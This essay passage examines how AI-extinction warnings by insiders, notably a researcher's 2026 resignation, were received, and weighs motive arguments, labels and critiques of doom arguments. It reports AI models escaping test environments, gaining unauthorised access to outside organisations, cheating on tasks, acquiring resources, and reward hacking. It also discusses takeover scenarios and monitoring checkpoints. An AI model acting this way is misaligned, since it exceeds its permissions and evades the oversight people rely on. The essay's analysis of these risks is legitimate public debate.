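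Insiders can also resign. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left the same month amid disputes over safety. Leike now works at Anthropic, so he is still paid by an AI company. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". He planned to take a degree in poetry, so his departure is harder to explain as a career move.

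People who leave AI companies may not be free to describe what they saw. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In a passage quoted by The Hill, they argued that whistleblower laws did not help much because those laws "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

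In July 2026, more than a thousand current AI employees backed one another's concerns by signing a joint letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would outrun anyone's capacity to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on July 28, the day it appeared, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). By August 2, the software developer Willison was quoting 1,324. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

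*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, reproduces an early tally that compared the number of signatories with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their employers, which takes less courage than contradicting them.

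The letter's wording was mild. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants nobody to build superintelligence, accused the drafters of "softpedaling". He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their test environments, while signatories could privately take it to mean the end of humanity. The blogger, who supports the letter, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because it let more people sign. The letter said only that society "may need the option to buy time", but some signatories were blunter in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which people had to coordinate to survive.

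### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social network X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On September 8 he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

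Coxon also tried to preempt the charge that such warnings are marketing. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their own technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

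That remark makes the marketing theory testable, at least in principle. If talk of extinction were a sales technique, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private, and Coxon reported the opposite. The difference between Gao's comment and the text he signed is a small example of the gap Coxon described. But Coxon named no executives and released no messages, so outsiders can't check his account. Executives also haven't always avoided the subject in public, since Altman and Hassabis signed a statement in 2023 that used the word "extinction".

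Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their stock becomes theirs, and Coxon left after four. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan, so Coxon probably gave up a lot of money by leaving. He still owns stock in OpenAI, however, so he could still gain if frightening talk makes AI companies more valuable, as the critics argue.

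Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied the same night that Coxon was "correct". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

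Hubinger confirmed less than many readers supposed. He endorsed Coxon's report of what people at the companies believe, but he also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly. His 10% estimate covered the ten years to 2036, whereas Coxon had written about the end of the decade. His most telling admission was probably that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He is in a position to know that, and it is awkward for a company to tell investors so just before a stock listing.

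Hubinger had also been giving such warnings for years. Newton cites a talk from 2022, when Anthropic was small and had not released Claude, so Hubinger is unlikely to have invented the fear to help the listing. But because his fear did not come from the systems of 2026, his repeating it adds little new evidence about them. People who have changed their minds provide more evidence. Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attributed his concern to recent progress (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026).

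An AI company employee who says AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone may be suspected of not meaning it. In his thread, Marks explained that developers continue because they have commercial incentives and believe that less responsible competitors would otherwise develop the technology first. He does safety research himself, hoping to make the worst outcomes less likely. The writer and computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, accepted that the employees meant what they said and criticized them more harshly because of it. In his view, the companies are acting against their market interest, probably because of an "unsettling ideology", and the warnings amount to boasting about it.

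Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of a warning that managers had ignored. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, respected him for leaving the stock behind but thought a post without specifics would produce more anxiety than change. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he revealed nothing that was not already public. Confidentiality agreements of the kind that employees protested in 2024 might explain his silence, though nobody has shown that one did. Coxon gave a simpler reason in his Axios interview, saying he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but expected that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

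On September 10 Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, dismissed Coxon's warning at a conference in Washington, saying that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" and that fears of data centres and of change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) adds that he expected the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government to limit any harm. His remarks mostly explained why people had believed Coxon and did not address whether the companies can control what they are building.

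Michael has interests too. He leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI quickly, and he helped run negotiations with Anthropic that collapsed when the company insisted on extra safeguards for military uses. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. If Coxon's stock is a reason to discount what he says, the lawsuit is also a reason to discount what Michael says.

Other people attacked Coxon personally. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, defended him against these attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). The article lists false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, a thread that cast him as a Democratic operative without real evidence, and a description of him as entry-level, though he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

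A more serious challenge concerned where Coxon's beliefs came from. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but calls him a "long-time AGI doomer" who belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company. If so, the popular story of an engineer who became frightened by what he was building is wrong, and his fear owes less to inside knowledge than it appeared to. His report of what his colleagues think could still be accurate.

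People also argued about how Coxon got his publicity. In a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a forum as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, the news site Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said a public-relations firm was booking his interviews, although he had said he was working with no outside organisation. If the sources are right, he was not candid about it, and that would weaken the parts of his account that rest on his word alone. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) says he believes Coxon acted in good faith, even though he considers total extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspects he also asked advocacy groups to spread the word, and regards that as normal practice.

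Unlike most of the coverage, Marcus then separated what Coxon could testify to from what he could not. After three years at the two companies, Coxon could describe what people there commonly think. But neither he nor his colleagues had any special knowledge of how a hostile machine would kill every human, which depends on how wars, supply chains and governments work. Marcus says he has never seen anyone in Coxon's camp deal with that question well. It is outside Marcus's field too. The same distinction applies to the rest of what Coxon said.

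| What Coxon said | Could he know it from his job? | What others added |
|---|---|---|
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Yes, for the people he worked with | Hubinger, Marks and Benton agree; Lambert guesses at a substantial group, perhaps not a majority |
| Executives sound calmer in public than in private | Yes, for those he heard | Marks finds senior staff more worried; no names or messages |
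| Neither company is acting responsibly | In part | Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best |
| No other human activity is as dangerous | No | It depends on arguments about systems that do not exist yet |

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views when Axios interviewed him on September 9, and 159 million when Newton wrote about it on September 10. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with Leike's 2024 post, which drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's February 2026 post, which drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. After roughly two days, Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views as Sharma's. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. Even so, the difference is very large, even though Leike was far better known than Coxon.

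Some of the response to the post may be due to the colleagues. Hubinger's reply came within hours, had 41 million views by September 10, and made the post hard to dismiss as one young man's opinion. Lichtenberg also points to hostility towards data centres. Pollsters and trackers saw American opinion turn against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64% of respondents did not think it good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already resent the industry may be readier to believe the worst of it. But high electricity prices are not evidence that AI will cause extinction, and the polls do not show that the people who objected to data centres were the ones who shared the post.

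The summer's incidents are a better candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and Anthropic's had compromised at least three organisations. Leike and Sharma had posted before any of this, and Coxon posted after it. Unlike electricity bills, the incidents are also evidence about the claim itself. Someone who became more worried in July that companies could lose control of their systems was responding to something relevant, though hacking a company is very far from causing human extinction.

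The July letter does not fit any of the three explanations well. More than 1,100 insiders signed it, many of them far senior to Coxon, after the attack on Hugging Face and well after opinion had turned against data centres. Yet Lichtenberg finds that no earlier episode, including the letter, drew anything like the immediate response Coxon got from politicians of both American parties. The letter did not centre on one person who had given something up, it did not use the word "kill", and it may also have been less lucky.

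Luck is central to the least flattering explanation. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term availability cascade for a chain reaction in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Lichtenberg pairs this with the information cascade, in which people sensibly copy one another.

A small example shows how copying can go wrong. Suppose that a warning is as likely to be true as false, and that people decide in turn whether to take it seriously. Each has a private hint that is right two times out of three, and each can see what earlier people decided. The first two follow their own hints and take the warning seriously. A third person whose hint points the other way should still join them, because two hints outweigh one, and so should everyone after that. A million people could all agree on the basis of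 two hints, even if both hints were wrong, and the chance that the warning is true would still be 80%, the same as after the second person.

A cascade can therefore spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and 159 million views do not make Coxon's claim more or less likely to be true than Sharma's. The idea explains the size of the response better than its timing, about which it implies only that some post was going to catch on eventually. Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the events of 2026 had dried out. He also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI's progress, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast on the same day. With only one viral post to study, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The incidents seem the most likely reason that the response came in September and not in February, and copying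 seems the most likely reason that it grew so large.

Lichtenberg describes the result as a shift in the Overton window. The term comes from Joseph Overton, a policy analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan, who argued in the 1990s that only some positions on an issue are politically safe at a given time, and that the range moves as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe. Within about two days of the post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, was calling the risk "scary as hell". The term describes this change but doesn't explain what caused it.

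### The charge that extinction talk serves the industry

Some critics think the industry itself changed which claims about AI risk are treated as credible. One is Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against cigarettes by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives protect themselves in a new way, by drawing attention to enormous future dangers so that discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look small. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement on extinction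 and praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril has no document or witness to show that executives planned it, and he says they more likely noticed the story's power and used it. Parts of his history are also shaky. He writes that American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, yet Galanos found scenarios of AI escaping control in a report from that year. The statement von der Leyen repeated came from a nonprofit, although company heads signed it. Kayser-Bril also says that the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes. He means this to show that the AI companies' strategy is new, but it could equally suggest that frightening the public is a poor way to sell a product.

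In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball argues that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that they now seem to believe it themselves, so nobody need be lying. In his account, the danger flatters them because it comes from their own genius, and journalists assume that those who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is right that an interviewer could have asked how anyone arrives at such a number. But his own examples fit less well with his claim that the industry imposed the story. He mentions Bostrom, Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom worked for an AI company, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the companies'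 main project.

Defenders of the insiders mostly vouch for their sincerity. Axios reports that its journalists had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded more and more "spooked", and argues that it is reckless to ignore people who have used unreleased models. Axios also concedes that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Months of private conversations are fair evidence against a publicity stunt, but they don't answer Ball's objection, since he already assumes that the insiders believe what they say.

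The critics also disagree about the motive. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction protects companies from regulation. Others cited by Axios think it is meant to invite regulation that only the largest companies could afford. Marcus thinks it brings in investment, while Newport thinks the companies are acting against their commercial interests for ideological reasons. Several of these could be true of different people. But if calling for regulation and avoiding it both count as proof of self-interest, nothing the companies do could count against the charge, and the charge then explains very little.

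Motive arguments can be used just as easily against the critics. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI in order to keep the technology unregulated. He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise the risk. By late September, each side was attributing the other's views to money.

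### What a motive can and cannot show

Goldman's ratio helps settle how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance that AI will escape human control within ten years, and then hears a warning from an employee who owns stock. If employees with stock would issue that warning whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10%. Dropping to 2% on learning about the stock would be a mistake, because it would treat the warning as evidence of safety. That would make sense only if employees were more likely to give warnings when there was no danger.

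Next suppose that the employee gives up the stock and the listener becomes certain that he is sincere. How far the listener should move depends on how common such fear would be among employees if the danger were real and if it were not. Newton observes that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts recruits, so many of its staff would probably be afraid even if they had nothing to fear. Say that 60% would be afraid if the danger were real and 40% if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, so the listener should raise the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 14%. These figures are invented, and the ratio would be higher at a company that hired without regard to such beliefs. But they show why Coxon's stock could settle little of the argument, even though much of the argument was about it.

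A speaker's motives do not matter when the evidence does not depend on the speaker's word. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which was not trying to raise OpenAI's valuation. Anthropic has hired METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, to investigate the three intrusions by Anthropic's models. Sceptics can still question motives because Anthropic is the client, but the investigation should produce findings that other engineers can examine.

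## Labels such as "doomer", "science fiction" and "hype", and the burden of proof

Few people who hear that AI could kill everyone will read METR's findings or any other investigation. They often hear what sort of person is making the argument before they hear the argument itself. A journalist or an opponent may introduce the speaker as a prophet of doom, a cult member, a salesman or a denier. Audiences expect prophets of doom to be wrong, cult members to repeat what their group believes, salesmen to exaggerate and deniers to ignore evidence. A speaker given one of these labels has to overcome that expectation before the audience will consider the argument.

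The presumption can be reasonable. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964, for example, the New Republic announced an age of famine, but obesity rose instead. Someone who knew nothing about AI except that it frightened people could use such a record to choose a starting probability that the fear is justified. But the record would have to include the alarms that were justified, such as warnings before 2020 of a pandemic.

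### Who uses which label

"Doomer" is probably the most common label. The Atlantic used it in the headline of Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (August 2025), and the line below described the same people as "harder to dismiss". After Coxon resigned in September 2026, President Trump declared himself "the Hoax Buster", and Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reported on his "war on AI doomers". A day later David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). "Hoax" is the more serious accusation because it implies lying, whereas a doomer may be sincere and merely gloomy. Coxon's colleagues had given good evidence that the fear inside the companies was real.

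"Doomer" also covers people who disagree widely. Yudkowsky has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.5%, or odds of 199 to 1. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Moving someone from 10% to Yudkowsky's figure would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,800, while moving someone from 1% to 10% would take a ratio of only 11. By that measure, a "doomer" at 10% is much closer to a sceptic at 1% than to Yudkowsky.

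Calling a warning science fiction implies that somebody made it up. In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors compared AI to an aircraft whose own engineers feared it would crash. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* quotes the writer Jathan Sadowski, who dismissed Harari and his co-authors as "three idiots telling scary sci-fi stories", and the computer scientist Noah Giansiracusa, who called the aircraft analogy "wildly misleading". Only Giansiracusa's criticism identified something specific that Harari could defend.

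Some writers combine the label with an argument. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport accused the AI companies of discussing "sci-fi scenarios" to avoid technical details, but he also made a technical claim, that larger language models will not be enough to reach superintelligence, which is many key innovations away. This claim about timelines will become more or less plausible as the systems develop. Five days later the news site Zeteo published Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, under a line saying that people were not "witnessing a sci-fi story". Soares evidently still needed to deny this, even after AI models had broken into other companies' computers over the summer.

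Religious labels come from both left and right. On November 24, 2026, the conservative outlet Blaze Media published Wilcox (2026), *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*. A day later the British magazine the New World published d'Ancona (2026), *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. Wilcox accuses Anthropic of amplifying fear to rig the industry's rules. D'Ancona complains that the company makes "pious claims" about preventing an apocalypse while bringing one closer. Both writers use the cult label, although Wilcox thinks the danger is exaggerated and d'Ancona takes it seriously.

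If Anthropic's staff did resemble a cult, their agreement would count for little, like that of Goldman's followers, but the resemblance would not be evidence that AI is safe. Newport goes further, accusing the companies of trying to summon "an AI messiah" and calling their employees "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". Many strange people have been right about technical questions, but Newport is mainly asking whether such people should be in charge of a dangerous technology, and their habits of mind do matter to that question.

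Critics use "hype" for both promises and warnings about AI. Religion News Service quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as saying, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign warnings are sincere, but think others describe AI as dangerous to advertise its power. Calling a warning "hype" repeats the accusation that it is marketing and assumes the accusation is true.

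People who profit from AI also accuse others of hype. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) draws on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York's AI scene. They contrasted their work with that of "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, but used and profited from the same promises that AI would transform the world. The researchers call this symbolic boundary-work, and found that it made the New York scene look legitimate. It also gave investment there a moral value, because putting money into sober companies seemed better than putting it into a craze. Finally, it set New York's sense of time apart from San Francisco's, which gave the New Yorkers' work its own urgency.

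Tyndall had done something similar when he praised science as practical to one audience and pure to another. The New Yorkers needed investors to believe in a transformation without seeming to exaggerate it themselves, and they managed this by contrasting themselves with San Franciscans. Interviews in one city cannot establish whether San Franciscans exaggerate more, but they do show that a speaker who denounces hype may be making the same forecast as the people he denounces.

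Sceptics of AI risk get labels too. In 2023 Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy published a survey of what they called AI risk scepticism. They compared it with other kinds of scientific scepticism and sorted the doubts by the mistaken thinking they saw behind each. This breaks Bloor's rule of symmetry, because it explains one side's beliefs by errors and assumes the other side simply saw the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares compare more optimistic safety researchers to alchemists who boasted they could turn lead into gold. The president has also labelled people who resist the technology itself, according to *Trump Declares AI Holdouts "THE ENEMY" As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (Kyrylenko, 2026), published in October 2026 by the New American, a right-wing magazine.

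### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on September 16, 2025, and it became a bestseller. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will pursue. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who crave ice cream. They expect a superintelligence to acquire similarly strange goals that leave no room for humans, and to win any conflict with humans. They also argue that engineers could not learn from failure, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. They therefore want governments to stop the research, forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips without monitoring, and destroy rogue data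 centres by air strike if necessary.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that reviewers like to reflect on an author or a cultural moment, but that all that matters with this book is whether its central claim is correct. In the New Statesman's *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) focuses instead on the author, Yudkowsky, who he writes is "not, however, a serious person". He describes Yudkowsky's unfinished schooling, his 661,619-word Harry Potter story and his admirers in Silicon Valley, and calls the movement around him "an often racist cult". The most sympathetic passage connects the death of Yudkowsky's younger brother in 2004 to a lifelong protest against mortality.

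That may well explain why Yudkowsky took up the subject. But near the end Watkins writes, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all", and a reader who accepted everything in the review still wouldn't know. The explanation also doesn't cover people such as Hinton, who reached a similar worry by a different route.

Many reviews combined both approaches. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review in the Spectator, calls the book "third-rate sci-fi" and mentions a violent group whose leader had read Yudkowsky's fiction. He also objects to the argument itself, saying that the book explains how current systems work and how easily a much stronger one could kill people, but not why every safeguard in between must fail. He adds that the book's plan for military strikes could start a nuclear war. The headline of Samuel (2025), *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling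 a worldview*, is harsher than the essay. Samuel, who is trained in philosophy, found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling" but also found the opposing arguments compelling, and set out to examine the assumptions and values behind both.

The promoters of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* used labels too, in this case the status of the people who endorsed it. The book's website carries praise from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security adviser, and the actor Mark Ruffalo. Bernanke's name might lead a reader who had dismissed Yudkowsky and Soares as cranks to reconsider, but his Nobel Prize is in economics, and his recommendation is no better evidence about machine learning than Hawking's was.

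Other reviewers disputed the premises. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, focuses on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human ability to far above it. Engineers really will get only one attempt if that happens, but if AI improves gradually, they can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones and correct their mistakes. Collier complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied that his argument did not depend on it, but she doubts that he can be certain of disaster without assuming it.

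Collier also noticed that the book's reason for fearing alien goals is that developers grow AI. Yudkowsky already feared alien goals in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. A conclusion can still be right after one supporting argument fails, but if it stays the same after a complete change in the technology, readers may wonder what evidence could ever change it. It would be hard to accuse Collier of hostility to the whole subject, since she calls herself a rationalist and worries about superintelligence.

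In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the analogy with evolution. They argue that natural selection controls behaviour loosely because it can change only the genome, which contains very little of what a brain learns. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every number in the network directly. They compare it to raising a child in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest. The child will very probably condemn it too. They add that the misbehaviour their opponents cite, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, looks human rather than alien. One reader replied that this isn't very reassuring, because a human with vastly superior intelligence could also be dangerous.

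Barnett and his co-authors say that Yudkowsky and Soares's method belongs to theology. They have an obvious interest in being right, because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But unlike most people who use religious labels, they explain what they mean. They say the theory concerns beings that do not exist, rests on long chains of reasoning and parables, and makes no prediction that anyone could check on earlier systems. The charge is therefore more than an insult, and Yudkowsky and Soares could rebut it by stating such a prediction. In the same essay, Barnett and his co-authors warn readers against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares's book "by simply calling them religious leaders".

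Events have since tested some of the reviewers' premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* maintained that language models "have no ability to act in the world" and that engineers build the goal-seeking parts of AI agents by traditional, interpretable methods. The attack on Hugging Face makes that very hard to defend. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), describes groups of OpenAI's agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. This is better evidence than a parable, but Barnett and his colleagues had already listed reward hacking among the plausible risks, and agents that break rules to score well on a test are closer to that than to a plot to exterminate humanity.

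Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, gives the most balanced assessment. He asks how hard it is to give AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before anyone built such an AI. On the second question, he suggests that cheap language models could monitor stronger systems and that laboratories could secure their models and biological equipment. On the third, he finds it implausible that the AI in the book's story could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, while its makers did no real safety testing and governments had no meaningful rules. In November 2026 AI did help to prove the hypothesis, but safety tests and some regulation were in place, roughly as Kraus expected.

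### TESCREAL and the ancestry of an idea

Watkins places Yudkowsky in the "TESCREAL Bundle", a term from Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who set out their argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements have overlapping members and, according to Gebru and Torres, a shared ambition to use technology to surpass humanity and fill the future with enhanced or digital people.

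Gebru and Torres trace the movements to Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that people in these movements finance and staff the race to build AGI, and that those who promise paradise and those who fear extinction have the same picture of the future. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, part of a series on modern eugenics, therefore advises readers who hear talk of existential risk to "look under the hood".

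The usual reply is that an idea's origins do not show it to be false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced statistical regression, and nobody rejects regression for that reason. Likewise, whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off does not depend on what the first people to make that claim thought about heredity. The reviewer in Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's transhumanist hopes but thinks it unwise to dismiss their warning.

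This reply does not answer everything Gebru and Torres say. They are largely explaining why wealthy people pursue AGI, and the history is relevant to that. It is also relevant to values, because someone who counts trillions of possible digital people may accept sacrifices today that others would refuse, and may regard some disasters as tolerable setbacks. Their paper also argues that AGI has no defined purpose, so engineers cannot test it for safety as they would test a system built for one job. That is a good argument whatever the history of transhumanism. But the ancestry of these ideas does not make a catastrophe less likely, so readers who use "TESCREAL" as a reason to ignore the question are making a mistake.

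### Three sceptical arguments, premise by premise

Objections to the case for existential risk have also lacked careful examination. Swoboda and colleagues noticed that academics had developed the case for the risk at length, while the objections appeared mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media. They restated three of the most popular objections as numbered premises and examined them. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but readers can check the premises themselves.

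The first argument is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Such talk is said to increase investment in AI, let executives dominate policy discussions, help companies steer attention to the future, and lead politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes, a present harm, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

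They conclude that the distraction argument lacks support, but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might help with present harms and do nothing about the risk of extinction. Their evidence is a handful of laws, search trends and funding records, which is too little to rule out distraction in a newsroom or a government office. Other researchers have since tested the argument in experiments with readers.

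The second argument is that AI becomes dangerous only through human frailty, when people are careless, greedy or malicious, and that since there are already good reasons to restrain such people, nobody needs to put much effort into scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that separate groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender could call their failure to coordinate another frailty, but then every technological accident counts as human frailty, and the premise becomes true by definition and gives no guidance on what to do. To learn which frailties matter most for superintelligence, someone would have to study the scenarios that the argument's defenders consider unnecessary.

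The third argument is that humanity will pass several checkpoints where it can stop. People could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of its electricity and chips, deny it weapons, or switch it off. Steven Pinker made the argument most briefly when he told people worried about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues consider this first checkpoint the most promising, but it requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no laboratory joined the pause of 2023. They think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could hack weapons systems, earn money and copy itself before anyone switched it off.

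Their reasoning is weaker here, because they infer from the definition of superintelligence that it would outwit people at each checkpoint. The magazine Reason objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and so assume from the start that an intelligent machine will steer it. A sceptic can accept the definition and still doubt that anyone will build a machine that meets it, or that better planning can overcome a shortage of electricity. That disagreement is narrower than the one between "doomers" and "deniers", and evidence about computer security and power supplies would help to settle it.

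### Who has to prove what

Reason begins its case against the book with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad holds the intelligence explosion to the same standard. He argues that few things grow at an accelerating rate for long, and that research tends to become harder as people use up the easy discoveries, so a forecast of runaway growth needs unusually strong support.

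In terms of Goldman's ratio, a claim is extraordinary when its starting probability is very low. If a listener gives it one chance in 1,000, the evidence must be about 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, just to bring the listener to even odds. The strength of evidence required therefore depends heavily on who decides whether the claim is extraordinary. Someone who groups the warning with science fiction may start at one in a million, while someone who groups it with industrial accidents may start at one in 20. The maxim is sound, but it provides no way to determine which starting point is right.

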